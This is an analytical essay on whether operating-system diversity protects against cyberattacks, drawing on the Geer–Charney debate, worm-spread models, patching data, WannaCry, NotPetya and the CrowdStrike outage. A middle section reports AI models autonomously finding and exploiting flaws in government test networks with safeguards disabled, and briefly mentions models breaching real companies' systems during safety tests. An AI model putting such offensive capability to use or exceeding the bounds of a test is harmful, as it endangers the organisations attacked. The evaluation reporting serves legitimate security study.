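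A later count from the same database is less encouraging. *Improving ICS Cyber Resilience through Optimal Diversification of Network Resources* (2018), a study of industrial control systems, concludes that a single flaw is likely to affect several products, including products from different makers. It recommends combining up-to-date products from different vendors, and gives as an example that Windows 10 shared no flaws with Windows XP. That zero is doubtful, because Microsoft had stopped supporting XP before it released Windows 10, and Garcia and colleagues warn that the database sometimes omits obsolete versions that have the flaw. The advice was also hard for some factories to follow, because WinCC, a widely used control program, ran only on Windows, and most of its releases did not fully support Windows 10.

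### What a database entry proves

When an entry names two systems, somebody has reported that one flaw affects both, but nobody has necessarily confirmed it on each. The database contains no working exploits, so an entry does not show that an attacker could use the flaw, let alone that one exploit would work unchanged on both systems.

The absence of a shared entry is even weaker evidence. Researchers pay more attention to popular software, and some flaws never reach the database. Two obscure systems may seem to have no flaws in common because few people have looked for them.

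The study by Garcia and colleagues also exaggerates the overlap because it combines all the releases of each system, whereas an organisation runs particular ones. Debian and Red Hat shared 11 remotely exploitable flaws, not counting those in applications. But when the team compared three releases of each, seven of the nine pairings shared no such flaws and the other two shared one each.

The counts also give trivial and disastrous flaws the same weight. Adjusting for severity would be difficult because the official severity ratings are unreliable. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026) found that different organisations often rate the same flaw differently, and that a single organisation sometimes gives different ratings to two flaws with identical descriptions.

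Perhaps the study's most important gap is that it covers only flaws the database classed as belonging to an operating system. An office that uses the same browser on Windows and Linux has the browser's flaws on both. Still, the difference between 253 shared flaws and 2 is too large for careless record-keeping to explain, so Geer was right that an operating system from another family has mostly different flaws.

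### How a shared component changes the odds

Even a modest overlap can remove much of the benefit. Suppose each of two systems has a 10 percent chance of a disastrous flaw in a given year. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both systems fail in the same year is 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1).

Suppose the two systems share a component that has a 5 percent chance of a flaw that brings both down. Each system's total risk is still 10 percent, so the rest of each system must fail with a probability q that satisfies 1 − 0.95 × (1 − q) = 0.10, which makes q about 5.3 percent. Both systems fail if the shared component fails, or if it works but the rest of each system fails independently. The probability of this is 0.05 + 0.95 × q², also about 5.3 percent. Adding the second system now cuts the risk of losing everything roughly in half, rather than to a tenth as it did without the shared component.

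| Arrangement | Everything fails | At least one system fails |
|---|---|---|
| One system | 10% | 10% |
| Two systems, nothing shared | 1% | 19% |
| Two systems, shared component with 1% risk | 1.8% | 18.2% |
| Two systems, shared component with 5% risk | 5.3% | 14.7% |

The figures are invented, but they show why it matters what the two systems have in common. If they share nothing, adding the second system nearly doubles the chances of a thief who can find the same file on either one, from 10 to 19 percent. According to the 2005 blog post *Thoughts on Monoculture*, Halvar Flake, a security researcher who wrote exploits, welcomed that prospect with the words "Joy. Please diversify!"

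### Twice the effort for both sides

These calculations treat a disastrous flaw as a chance event. Crispin Cowan, chief scientist at the security company Immunix, thought this was a mistake. On 25 August 2003, a month before *CyberInsecurity* appeared, he warned on the Bugtraq mailing list that security is "fundamentally different from fault tolerance". Variety protects against random faults, he wrote, but an intelligent adversary can defeat two different systems with about twice the effort of defeating one. The defender also spends about twice as much to run both.

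Cowan thought that with a second operating system, an attacker would need somewhat less than twice the effort, because the two systems would share some mistakes. The defender's cost would somewhat more than double, because the systems would also have to work together. In Boston the next year, Charney made a similar point about attackers.

Suppose we change the worked example so that the two systems share no code, but a determined attacker appears in one year out of five and then has a 50 percent chance of breaking into each. Each system still fails in 10 percent of years. Both fail in 5 percent of years (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5), almost as often as with the shared component, because the same person is attacking both. Once the attacker has broken into one system, the chance of breaking into the other is that attacker's success rate, 50 percent.

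Geer answered that diversity leaves fewer people with enough skill to attack, or in effect that most attackers have a low success rate. Bob Rogers, another Bugtraq reader, had given a reason to believe this five days before Cowan's message. In *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*, Rogers (2003) compared running the Apache web server on an ordinary Intel-type processor and on a Sparc, a much rarer kind. Attackers had plenty of ready-made code for Intel-type processors but little for the Sparc. Rogers reasoned that because people often assemble exploits from one another's work, a smaller community takes longer to produce one, which gives the owner of the rare machine more time to install a patch.

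Neither Rogers nor Cowan offered measurements. Rogers's argument is also a stronger case for using an unusual system than for Geer's remedy, which would make both systems common.

Cowan's argument is also limited, because it covers only the defense of a single resource. In an earlier message, which Rogers quotes, he accepted that variety helps the "species" to survive even if it does little for the individual. He thereby conceded much of what Geer wanted, since Geer was concerned with whole societies. For example, a government benefits if half its offices keep running through an attack, even if each office is no safer than before.

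Doubling both sides' costs also burdens defenders more than attackers, because an attacker can develop an exploit once and use it on thousands of organisations, while each organisation that runs two systems pays for them every year. With two operating systems, an attacker has to develop only two exploits, however many computers run them. Coffman and Gearhart explain why automatic variation should do better. If every copy of a program is different, the attacker has to develop a new exploit for each one, at least until the copies turn out to have enough in common for one exploit to work on many.

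### AI lowers the price

In 2003, writing an exploit mainly took a skilled person's time. By 2026, AI models could do much of this work. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws across major operating systems when the company's security testers instructed it to look for them, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that the same model was the first to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

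AISI then built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the hardest of them without human help. This network had stronger security controls, and its designers had not planted a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had medians of $429 and 42.6 hours, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

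AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The $168 is therefore not the price of breaking into a real company, and AISI did not measure the price of attacking one more platform. But the figure gives an idea of how Cowan's bargain has changed. If a second operating system doubled the attacker's bill, the attacker would pay another $168, while the defender would still need people who could run both systems. AI may make running both systems cheaper too, though probably not by as much.

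AI also raises the attacker's chance of success, which may matter more than the price. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, describes setting models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. On challenges rated hard, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 17 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 39 percent. Suppose an organisation ran two systems of that difficulty, and breaking into one did not affect the chance of breaking into the other. Sol would break into both about 3 percent of the time (0.17²) and Astra about 15 percent (0.39²). The chance of breaking into one system a little more than doubles, while the chance of breaking into both rises about fivefold, so a second system reduces the risk by a smaller proportion as attackers improve.

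This is a rough guide, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, which suggests the difficulty ratings don't mean much for that model. An attacker could also try more than once. However, neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

The advantage Rogers saw in rare systems is probably shrinking as well. It depended on a shortage of people who knew how to attack them, and a model that can attack many kinds of system removes that shortage. A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber risk by developing working exploits for many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached that level. Rare systems may even be easy targets, because few people have searched them for flaws.

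Even when flaws are easy to find, Windows and Linux have different ones. A worm that carries one exploit cannot spread from one system to the other, and a faulty update to one leaves the other running. Using both systems loses value mainly against an attacker willing to look for a second flaw.

### Whether defenders gain as much

Software makers can use the same models to find flaws first. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in a November 2026 speech that large suppliers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

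If this work makes flaws harder to find, a second system regains value. Suppose better software cuts a determined attacker's success rate on each system from 50 percent to 10 percent. The chance of losing a given system falls by a factor of 5, but the chance of losing both falls by a factor of 25, from 25 percent to 1 percent. AI's effect on the value of diversity therefore depends on whether it helps attackers exploit flaws faster than it helps everyone else remove them.

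David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders, because defenders cannot yet use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). But when Martin reported this in September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, though it said none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

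That last detail suggests that most victims in 2026 did not face the secret flaws Geer feared. The AI models that got into real companies' systems during safety tests that summer also used mostly basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, which a second operating system does little to prevent.

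## How large a share is too large?

Even if different operating systems mostly have different flaws, anyone who wants to use diversity as a defence must decide how many systems are enough. The answers ranged from two to millions. Geer and colleagues would have allowed one system up to 50 percent of the computers in a government or critical industry. In the Boston debate Geer also mentioned 43 percent, which he took from a simulation. Charney gave much larger numbers to argue that diversity was impractical as a defence. In USENIX's *Renowned Experts Debate Information Security Risks of an Operating System Monoculture* (2004), an announcement published a month before the debate, he said that useful diversity would take "hundreds if not thousands" of operating systems, and that this would make security even harder. eWeek reported that in the debate itself he raised the number to millions and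 doubted that this could work in practice.

These figures are so far apart partly because the people who gave them had different losses in mind.

### Where the 43 percent came from

Sean Gorman and three colleagues at George Mason University ran the simulation, which they described in *A Predator Prey Approach to Diversity Based Defenses in Heterogeneous Networks*. They built an artificial scale-free network of 12,000 machines, in which a few machines had very many connections and most had only a few. They made a random 1 percent of the machines vulnerable to an attack, let the attack spread through them, and counted how many machines were cut off from the network. Then they repeated this with 2 percent, 3 percent and so on up to 100.

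When Gorman and colleagues assigned the flaw to machines at random, the number of machines cut off rose steadily until 43 percent were vulnerable, then jumped almost vertically. Beyond that point, large parts of the network could no longer communicate with each other. When they gave the flaw to the best-connected machines first, the jump came at about 17 percent.

They warned readers not to treat these as "hard numbers", since the results could vary widely with the shape of the network and the type of attack. They still thought the findings raised a question for antitrust law, because a network that breaks apart also harms people who never bought the dominant product.

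The model fits routers, the devices that pass traffic across the Internet, much better than it fits desktop computers. It treats every machine as a link between its neighbours, so losing one can cut off others that still work. Losing a router can do this, but losing a desktop computer does not. The 43 percent figure is therefore better evidence about routers than about Windows. Gorman was interested in both. Posting to a mailing list for network operators as sgorman1 (2004), he noted that people worried about diversity had cited Cisco's 86 percent share of the router market as well as Microsoft's 97 percent share of operating systems.

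Evidence from real router networks suggests that no single percentage can serve as the limit. In *Would Diversity Really Increase the Robustness of the Routing Infrastructure*, Caballero, Kampouris and colleagues studied several networks, including a very large American provider's as of October 2006. They asked how much of each network would stay connected if every router running one maker's software failed at once. For the large provider, five kinds of software were enough for good results, with two for the backbone routers that carry long-distance traffic and three for the access routers that connect customers.

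The provider already had eight kinds of router software, but two of them ran on more than 90 percent of its routers, and the network held up badly if either of the two in the backbone failed. Adding a ninth would not have helped much. Caballero and colleagues got better results by evening out the shares and changing which routers ran what. They also found that scattering the kinds at random worked poorly, because a failure then broke paths throughout the network. It was better to give each region a single kind, so that a failure removed a block of neighbouring routers and left the rest connected. They measured only whether routers could still reach each other, not whether the surviving links could carry all the traffic.

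### When an attack keeps spreading

Worms have a simpler threshold, which epidemiologists use for diseases. If every machine were vulnerable, one infected machine would infect some number R of others before somebody cleaned it or disconnected it. If only a share s of machines is vulnerable, it would infect R × s others. The outbreak grows while R × s is greater than 1 and dies out when it is less.

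The largest safe share is therefore 1/R. A slow worm with an R of 2 cannot keep spreading on a platform with less than half the machines, so the 50 percent limit would work against it. But a worm with an R of 10 still spreads on a platform with 20 percent of the machines, since each infected machine infects two more. Stopping it would take at least ten platforms of equal size, and slightly more to be safe.

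In his December 2005 article, *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer estimated that about 30 percent of the laptops at security conferences were Macs and 35 percent ran Linux. He concluded that there was "approximately zero chance of cascade failure" among them, and pointed out that this agreed with Gorman's 43 percent. But he overlooked that a worm with an R of 4 would spread through any group with a 30 percent share.

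Fast worms have a much higher R than that. Moore and colleagues found that early in Slammer's spread, each copy probed about 4,000 random addresses a second. Of the Internet's 4.3 billion or so addresses, roughly 75,000, or one in 57,000, led to a vulnerable machine. At that rate, an infected machine would find a new victim every 14 seconds, or about 250 in an hour. Many sites took roughly an hour to start blocking the worm, so Slammer could have kept spreading, though very slowly, among as few as 300 vulnerable machines.

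If half of Slammer's victims had used a different database program, the worm would have needed about twice as long to reach the other half, perhaps 20 minutes instead of 10, which is still too fast for anyone to react. Moore and colleagues concluded that small populations of vulnerable machines had become more attractive targets, and estimated that a similar worm could infect 20,000 machines in under an hour.

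The Witty worm proved them right the following year. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, estimated that about 12,000 computers were vulnerable, and the worm reached most of them within 45 minutes. They observed that users of less common software had thought they were fairly safe from such attacks. A realistic limit on market share would have reduced the number of victims but would not have stopped either worm from spreading.

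Some attacks can't search so freely, and for them market share matters a great deal. In *Understanding the spreading patterns of mobile phone viruses*, Wang, González and colleagues (2009) used a phone company's records of calls and locations to simulate a virus that sent itself in a multimedia message to everyone in a phone's address book. It could infect only phones with the same operating system, so it stopped when it ran out of contacts who used that system. When a system had less than 9.5 percent of the market, its users formed small groups with no links between them, and a large outbreak was impossible. The biggest smartphone system of the time had about 3 percent of all phones, which Wang and colleagues thought was why no large outbreak had happened.

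Above the threshold, a virus's reach grew faster than the operating system's share. In a sample of the network, an operating system on 75 percent of phones had 80 percent of its users in one connected group, so a virus released in that group could reach 60 percent of all phones. An operating system on the other 25 percent had only 6 percent of its users in its largest connected group, so a virus released there could reach only 1.5 percent of all phones.

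The second virus spread by Bluetooth to phones within ten metres. It had no market-share threshold, because people move around and every vulnerable phone eventually comes close to an infected one. But it took several months to reach all the phones running an operating system with a 1 percent share, while at a 30 percent share it reached 85 percent of the system's phones in a few hours. A smaller share therefore left more time to distribute a fix, though it gave no useful delay against Slammer.

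A virus writer can also get around the 9.5 percent threshold. *New generation of mobile phone viruses and corresponding countermeasures* (2010) considers a message-borne virus that also tries numbers outside the address book. These extra links connect otherwise isolated groups of phones, so the virus can spread widely even on a system whose share is below the threshold. The share that is safe may therefore depend on how the virus spreads.

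A reply to Gorman's message on the mailing list gives another reason to want small shares. With ten products at 10 percent each, a given exploit would fail nine times out of ten, and each failure might set off an alarm. This deters an attacker who targets one organisation and wants to stay unnoticed. It does little against a worm like Slammer, whose probes nearly all failed anyway.

### A fifth of one percent

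Charney objected that diversity would need millions of different systems. He based this on the Slammer worm, which had caused great disruption while infecting less than 0.2 percent of the machines on the Internet.

That evidence does not imply a need for millions of operating systems, however. If each one's share had to stay below 0.2 percent, the world would need a little over 500, which is closer to the figure Charney had given in May. Even 500 would probably make floods more likely. To flood the network, an attacker needs a flaw in only one system, and among 500, some of them written by very small teams, at least one would almost always have a flaw. This supports Charney's conclusion that diversity is a poor defence against flooding, at least when the variants are separate products that attackers can break one at a time.

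The damage was also more local than he implied. According to Moore and colleagues, most backbone providers seemed to stay stable, and most of the disruption came from infected machines filling their own site's connection or crashing equipment there. A second operating system within a site would not have helped, since one infected server could cut off every computer in the building. But an organisation with no vulnerable machines was much less likely to suffer, so diversity between organisations would have limited the harm. Moore and colleagues recommended addressing the problem more directly, by preventing any small number of machines from using all of a critical network's capacity.

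### More breaches, fewer disasters

Much of the quarrel comes down to a short calculation, which extends the earlier example of two systems that share nothing. Suppose a society divides its computers equally among k platforms. Each year an attacker breaches each platform with probability p, independently of the others, and a breach takes down every computer on that platform.

The chance that a platform survives is 1 − p, so the chance that all of them survive is (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of losing every platform is pᵏ. Each platform has 1/k of the computers, so the average share lost is k × (1/k) × p, which is simply p however many platforms there are. With p at 10 percent, the results are as follows:

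| Equal platforms | At least one breached | All breached | More than 40% of computers lost | Average share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% | 19% | 10% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 0.1% | 2.8% | 10% |

Someone who fears losing every computer at once should want more platforms, because two cut that risk to a tenth of what it is with one, and three cut it to a hundredth. Someone who fears any breach at all, such as a company whose secrets are on every machine or the operator of a network that any one platform could flood, should want only one. For such a network, three platforms multiply the risk by 2.7, close to the threefold increase that one of Felten's readers had suggested on the CITP blog. Someone who cares only about the average number of computers lost has no reason to prefer one platform or several.

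Geer was thinking of the "All breached" column and Charney mostly of the column before it, so both could be right.

The fourth column is the most useful for setting a limit. It describes a society that can cope with losing 40 percent of its computers but no more. Adding a second platform nearly doubles this society's risk of disaster, because losing either one takes away half the computers. Adding a third reduces the risk to 2.8 percent, because two platforms would have to fail in the same year. A 50 percent limit therefore makes sense only for a society that can cope with losing half its computers. In general, a platform's share is too large if people could not do without the computers that run it.

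How large a failure people can tolerate depends on whether the surviving machines can take over the work. A sceptical column in Communications of the ACM gives the example of a Canadian tax system that failed, leaving nobody able to submit a return. Running the Irish tax system on different software would not have helped. A second Canadian system would have helped only if it applied exactly the same rules. If each essential service depends on one platform, with hospitals on one and banks on another, a country with three platforms loses at least one essential service more often than a country with one platform.

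If the platforms share components, the chance that they all fail together is higher than pᵏ. The table also assumes that p stays the same, but running two systems may raise it, as Schneier argued when he preferred one platform run by experts. Still, p would have to rise from 10 to about 32 percent to cancel the protection against total loss. At that point p² equals 10 percent, so two platforms are as likely to fail together as one was to fail alone. The average share lost would also have risen to 32 percent. A country might accept a smaller increase to avoid collapse, but few businesses would.

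Nobody knows the value of p for a disastrous breach. Geer wrote in his essay for the Hoover Institution that hidden correlations make extreme losses more likely than people expect, and that anyone who is unsure of the extremes is also unsure of the average. This is a reason to distrust the average column, since a single very bad year could outweigh decades of ordinary ones.

### Geer's sums of 2005

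In the article where he cited the 43 percent, Geer also tried to estimate how many of the world's PCs were already hijacked. He started with the security company Symantec's figure that attackers were adding 30,000 machines a day to botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers. He assumed that a machine stayed hijacked for 100 days before its owner repaired it or reinstalled the software, and that the world had 200 million PCs.

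The method is standard in public health, where the number of people who are ill equals the number of new cases a day times the length of the illness. But 30,000 × 100 is 3 million, which is 1.5 percent of 200 million, not the 15 percent given in the article. Geer remarked that the 15 percent felt high. The error comes from writing 30,000 as 30 × 10⁴ instead of 3 × 10⁴.

Readers noticed the slip when Schneier (2005), *Monocultures and Operating Systems*, linked to the article. One suggested that the printer had lost a decimal point from "3.0". That would explain the powers of ten, but not why the text also gives 15 percent. To reach 15 percent, attackers would have had to capture 300,000 machines a day, or keep each one for nearly three years. The true share may have been higher than 1.5 percent, because Symantec's figure covered only botnets and Geer also had spyware in mind, but the numbers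 he used do not establish that.

His other estimate is correct given its assumptions. He assumed that any infection that gets into a company spreads to every machine. With y machines, each with probability x of bringing in an infection, the chance that the company goes down is 1 − (1 − x)ʸ. Setting this to 50 percent gives x = 1 − 0.5^(1/y). For 5,000 machines, x is about 0.00014, or 1 in 7,200, and for 100,000 machines it is about 1 in 144,000. A large company can therefore be more likely than not to go down even if the risk from each machine is tiny.

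Another of Schneier's readers objected that infections in a monoculture are not independent, so Geer should not have multiplied the probabilities. The objection is partly right. Geer's formula allows for complete dependence once an infection is inside, but it treats each machine's chance of bringing one in as independent. If the same event tends to expose many machines together, the chance that at least one lets in an infection is lower than the formula gives, and the company can tolerate a somewhat higher risk per machine.

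The formula also has no term for operating systems. The damage comes from its assumption that nothing inside the company stops an infection, and a reader called Filias Cupio proposed changing that instead. A company could keep one operating system and put firewalls between ten parts of its network. With 5,000 machines at Geer's level of risk, the chance of an infection somewhere is still 50 percent, but each part of 500 machines has only a 6.7 percent chance of going down. The average loss falls from half the company's machines to about a fifteenth. Splitting the machines evenly between two operating systems, with no infection able to cross between them, would help less, because each half would have a 29 percent chance of going down.

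The firewalls would have to hold, however, and they are software too. Witty got in through a flaw in firewall products.

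## Does uniformity make systems easier to repair?

Patching, like diversity, protects against a worm by reducing the number of machines it can infect. Once half of all Windows computers have a patch, the flaw exposes no more machines than it would if Windows had half its market share and nobody had patched. If a common system let people patch quickly enough, it could give much of the protection that Geer and his co-authors wanted from a second operating system, at least against flaws its maker knew about.

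### One patch to test

A patch can stop other software from working, so an organisation usually has to test it against its own programs before installing it. If every machine has the same software and settings, one round of testing covers them all. Five kinds of machine need five rounds, and perhaps five patches from different makers. Warnings are also simpler when the same instructions apply to everybody. In a 2004 audit, Dacey's office listed patching dissimilar systems among the main difficulties federal agencies faced, along with patching systems that had to keep running, a problem that uniformity doesn't solve.

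Geer and colleagues complained that patches came too often, about one a week in 2003, and regularly created new flaws. They gave no figure for how often patches created flaws.

Their complaint is a weak reason to add a second operating system, which would need patches of its own. Dark Reading's *Microsoft, Divide Thyself* (2006) did find one advantage in having several suppliers, because their patches arrive on different days. A company that standardised on Windows would have to test everything from laptops to cash machines on the second Tuesday of every month. Using several suppliers spreads out the testing, though it probably also adds to the total.

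### How quickly users install patches

Qualys, the company behind the half-life that Geer cited, scanned computers over the Internet to measure how long flaws stayed open. It found 1.24 million vulnerabilities in 18 months. Qualys (2003) reported that critical flaws had a half-life of 30 days, meaning that users fixed half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 30 days. Less serious flaws lasted longer. Qualys also found that 80 percent of exploits were available within 60 days of a flaw's release. At the rate for critical flaws, a quarter of the machines would still have been vulnerable after 60 days.

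If the half-life is h days, the share of machines still unpatched after t days is 0.5^(t/h). Geer said in Boston that a half-life curve means that "for constant effort you never finish." Suppose an organisation has 10,000 vulnerable machines and a half-life of 30 days. It has 5,000 left to patch after 30 days, 2,500 after 60 and 1,250 after 90. It needs 130 days to patch 95 percent of them and 199 days to patch 99 percent.

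Qualys reported that by 2005 the half-life of critical flaws had fallen from 21 to 19 days on machines facing the Internet and from 62 to 48 days on internal ones. It attributed much of the drop to software makers' regular patch schedules. But according to the blog post *The Half-life of Vulnerabilities is still 30 Days* (2009), the average half-life was 29.5 days in a much larger 2008 scan of 80 million addresses.

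The table applies the formula to three attacks that exploited flaws with existing patches. WannaCry and NotPetya were outbreaks of 2017.

| Time since the patch | Unpatched, 19-day half-life | Unpatched, 30-day half-life | Unpatched, 48-day half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 days (Blaster) | 39% | 55% | 69% |
| 59 days (WannaCry) | 12% | 26% | 43% |
| 105 days (NotPetya) | 2% | 9% | 22% |

These are illustrations, not counts of the machines that were vulnerable on those dates. Patching doesn't always follow a half-life. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks and flaws, found that for most vulnerabilities the number of affected systems visible from the Internet fell at a roughly steady rate and then levelled out.

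Faster patching has the same limit as a smaller market share: it can stop a slow worm, but not one as fast as Slammer.

### What the standard desktop achieved

Qualys's averages do not show whether uniform organisations patch faster than others. The best evidence on that question comes from the US Air Force's standard desktop. Nextgov's *Air Force desktop initiative named top cybersecurity success story* (2007) reported that the Air Force had cut its patching time from 57 days to less than 72 hours. With an attack like Blaster, which came 26 days after the patch, the Air Force would have finished patching more than three weeks before the attack instead of a month after it.

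Nextgov's *Lessons From A Software Revolution* (2010) put the Air Force's savings at $100 million a year in testing and administration, and said that help desk calls had fallen by half. Microsoft also agreed to test every security patch on the Air Force's configuration before releasing it. This addressed the 2003 report's complaint about patches that break things, but only a very large customer could have negotiated such an agreement.

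Uniformity probably wasn't the only reason the Air Force could patch faster. Lieutenant General Michael Peterson, its chief information officer, said patching had taken 57 days because staff had to work on each machine by hand, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Every Second Counts*. By 2009 the service was using automated tools run from a central command, as Nextgov's *Security First* (2009) describes. An organisation could also automate patching on two operating systems, though it would have to do more testing. The Air Force changed its configurations and its methods together, so its figures combine the two effects.

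According to Nextgov, the Air Force and the National Security Agency had found that configuration and patching problems enabled 85 percent of successful attacks on military and civilian Windows systems around 2002. This suggests that good management could have stopped most of these attacks. The experts at the 2007 Air Force workshop had wanted a figure like this, but it doesn't quite answer their question because they counted an attack on a programming mistake as a technology attack even if a patch existed, whereas the 85 percent combines such attacks with those that exploited mistakes in settings.

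*Implementation of Commonly Accepted Security Configurations for Windows Operating Systems* (Johnson, 2007), a White House order for other agencies to follow the Air Force, gave them until 1 February 2008 to adopt standard settings for Windows XP and Vista. The programme became known as the Federal Desktop Core Configuration. *On standard configurations*, a blog post from CERIAS, Purdue University's security research centre, pointed out that the order applied only to machines running Windows, so agencies could still use other systems, and argued that they should. Standard settings and diversity are compatible in principle, since each operating system can have its own standard.

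The results were much less clear than the Air Force's. In a 2010 audit, the Government Accountability Office found that none of the 24 major agencies had applied all the settings to all the covered machines. Some settings stopped staff from printing over the network or blocked legitimate government websites. The Department of the Interior's inspector general found that the department's machines complied with 68 percent of the settings on average.

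The audit office thought the programme could make patching quicker, because agencies would have fewer configurations to test. Officials at two agencies credited the settings with protecting them from recent malicious software, and one agency expected to save $10 million to $15 million a year by setting its computers to use less electricity. But neither the White House nor the agencies had measured how much the programme reduced risks or costs. Agencies reported more than three times as many security incidents in fiscal year 2008 as in 2006, but this is weak evidence of the programme's effect, since agencies had only begun to adopt the settings and may also have become better at reporting them.

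### WannaCry and a patch that hospitals had not installed

WannaCry was a worm that carried ransomware, software that locks a computer's files so that attackers can demand payment to release them. It exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. Microsoft had issued a patch for supported versions of Windows in March 2017, and the worm struck on 12 May. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

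The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that the worm disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service (NHS). It locked devices at 34 of them, and the other 46 had problems such as having to shut down email as a precaution. It also infected 595 general practices. Five hospitals' emergency departments sent some patients elsewhere, and NHS England estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were cancelled.

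Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7 and lacked the patch, though many people blamed Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had sent critical alerts in March and April telling organisations to install the patch. The Department of Health had no formal way to check whether they had done so, and NHS Digital could not order them to act. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

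The NHS therefore had the disadvantage of a monoculture, a shared flaw, without the main advantage, because hundreds of organisations managed its computers separately. SC Media's *How to cut patchwork and save a cool 100m* reports that the Air Force, by contrast, could keep computers with the wrong settings off its network under a policy called "comply or do not connect". The critics were right that one well-managed system is easier to repair, but buying the same software does not ensure good management. WannaCry also supports Ranum's point about firewalls, because the National Audit Office found that properly managed firewalls would have protected even unpatched organisations.

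A security researcher stopped the WannaCry attack that evening by activating a "kill switch" in the worm. Every copy tried to contact the same Internet domain, and once the researcher had activated that domain, the copies stopped locking devices. Because the copies were uniform in this respect, a single countermeasure worked against all of them.

### NotPetya and an organisation that had patched

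NotPetya came six weeks later, on 27 June 2017. Microsoft (2017) reported that the attackers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and sent the malware to customers through the program's update service. Customers who installed the update, as security experts normally advise, infected their own computers. The malware looked like ransomware but was meant to destroy data. The *NotPetya/ExPetr Cyberattack Case Study* puts the damage at more than $10 billion.

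Once inside an organisation, NotPetya could spread through the flaw that WannaCry had used. It could also steal login details from one machine and use them to run commands on others with Windows administration tools, as Microsoft's *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017) explains. Microsoft found that it spread mostly the second way, probably because WannaCry had prompted so many organisations to patch. According to Microsoft's *Overview of Petya, a rapid cyberattack*, NotPetya spread throughout one organisation that had patched 97 percent of its machines.

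That organisation had quickly done what the critics recommended. Its weakness was that a login stolen from one machine worked on many others, which the Air Force workshop would have called a trust attack. A second operating system would have stopped this version of NotPetya from running on some machines. But an organisation could also have limited the damage by keeping administrators' passwords off ordinary computers, probably at a lower cost.

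NotPetya also damaged the tools needed for repair, and many organisations lost their backup software and the systems they used to reinstall Windows. Some had to work from printed instructions because the servers that held their recovery plans were down. At others, Microsoft email accounts still worked in the cloud, but staff could not log in because the servers that checked their passwords had failed. An organisation that runs everything on Windows may repair one broken machine quickly but struggle when they all break at once. A few machines not running Windows, or backups kept offline, would have helped, even if the machines were too few to do the organisation's normal work.

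### CrowdStrike and the faulty update

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of Windows and watches for attacks. The company frequently sends out small updates that describe new threats. On 19 July 2024 an error in one of these updates crashed Windows, and most affected machines crashed again whenever they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed about 8.5 million machines by then.

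In 2003 the complaint was that users installed updates too slowly. CrowdStrike's customers received its faulty update almost at once. Even those who had chosen to run an older version of the software as a precaution received it, because that choice did not cover threat updates. These updates are sent quickly to protect machines from new attacks, so nobody had time to notice the mistake.

The machines took far longer to repair than to fail. Since they could not run long enough to download a correction, somebody usually had to start each one in a special mode and delete the faulty file. At 15 minutes a machine, 8.5 million repairs would take more than two million hours, or about a thousand years of one person's working time. Uniformity did help in one way, because the same instructions worked nearly everywhere.

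*Cyberpandemic strikes a crowd*, from ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors, put the possible worldwide cost at more than $1 billion, with indirect losses many times greater. Delta Air Lines claimed to have lost $500 million. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed poor management at Delta, and other organisations did recover much sooner than Delta.

The 8.5 million machines were less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. Their failure caused so much disruption because large organisations such as airlines and hospitals used CrowdStrike, often on nearly every machine. The update crashed only Windows computers that ran CrowdStrike. An airline could have kept half its check-in desks open by running a different security product on them, without changing their operating system. The monoculture behind the failure was narrower than the one the 2003 report described, and nobody could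 have identified it from Windows's market share alone.

### The argument returns

*CyberInsecurity* gained new readers after the CrowdStrike outage. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Systemic Concentrated Cyber Risks* quoted it alongside a passage from 2024 and said nobody could tell the two were 21 years apart. The Wilson Center's *Responding to the CrowdStrike Outage* accepted that diverse software costs more, makes it harder for agencies to work together and needs skilled staff whom governments already struggle to find. It still concluded that Microsoft's ubiquity was dangerous.

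Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan wrote about the outage in Lawfare that month. They blamed market incentives more than any one product. Spare capacity and careful testing cost money every day but help only in a rare disaster, so companies that compete on price cut them, and the system becomes brittle. Schneier and Raghavan wanted companies to break parts of their own systems on purpose, as Netflix does, to find out whether the rest keeps working. This fits Schneier's change of mind in 2010 about adding a second operating system.

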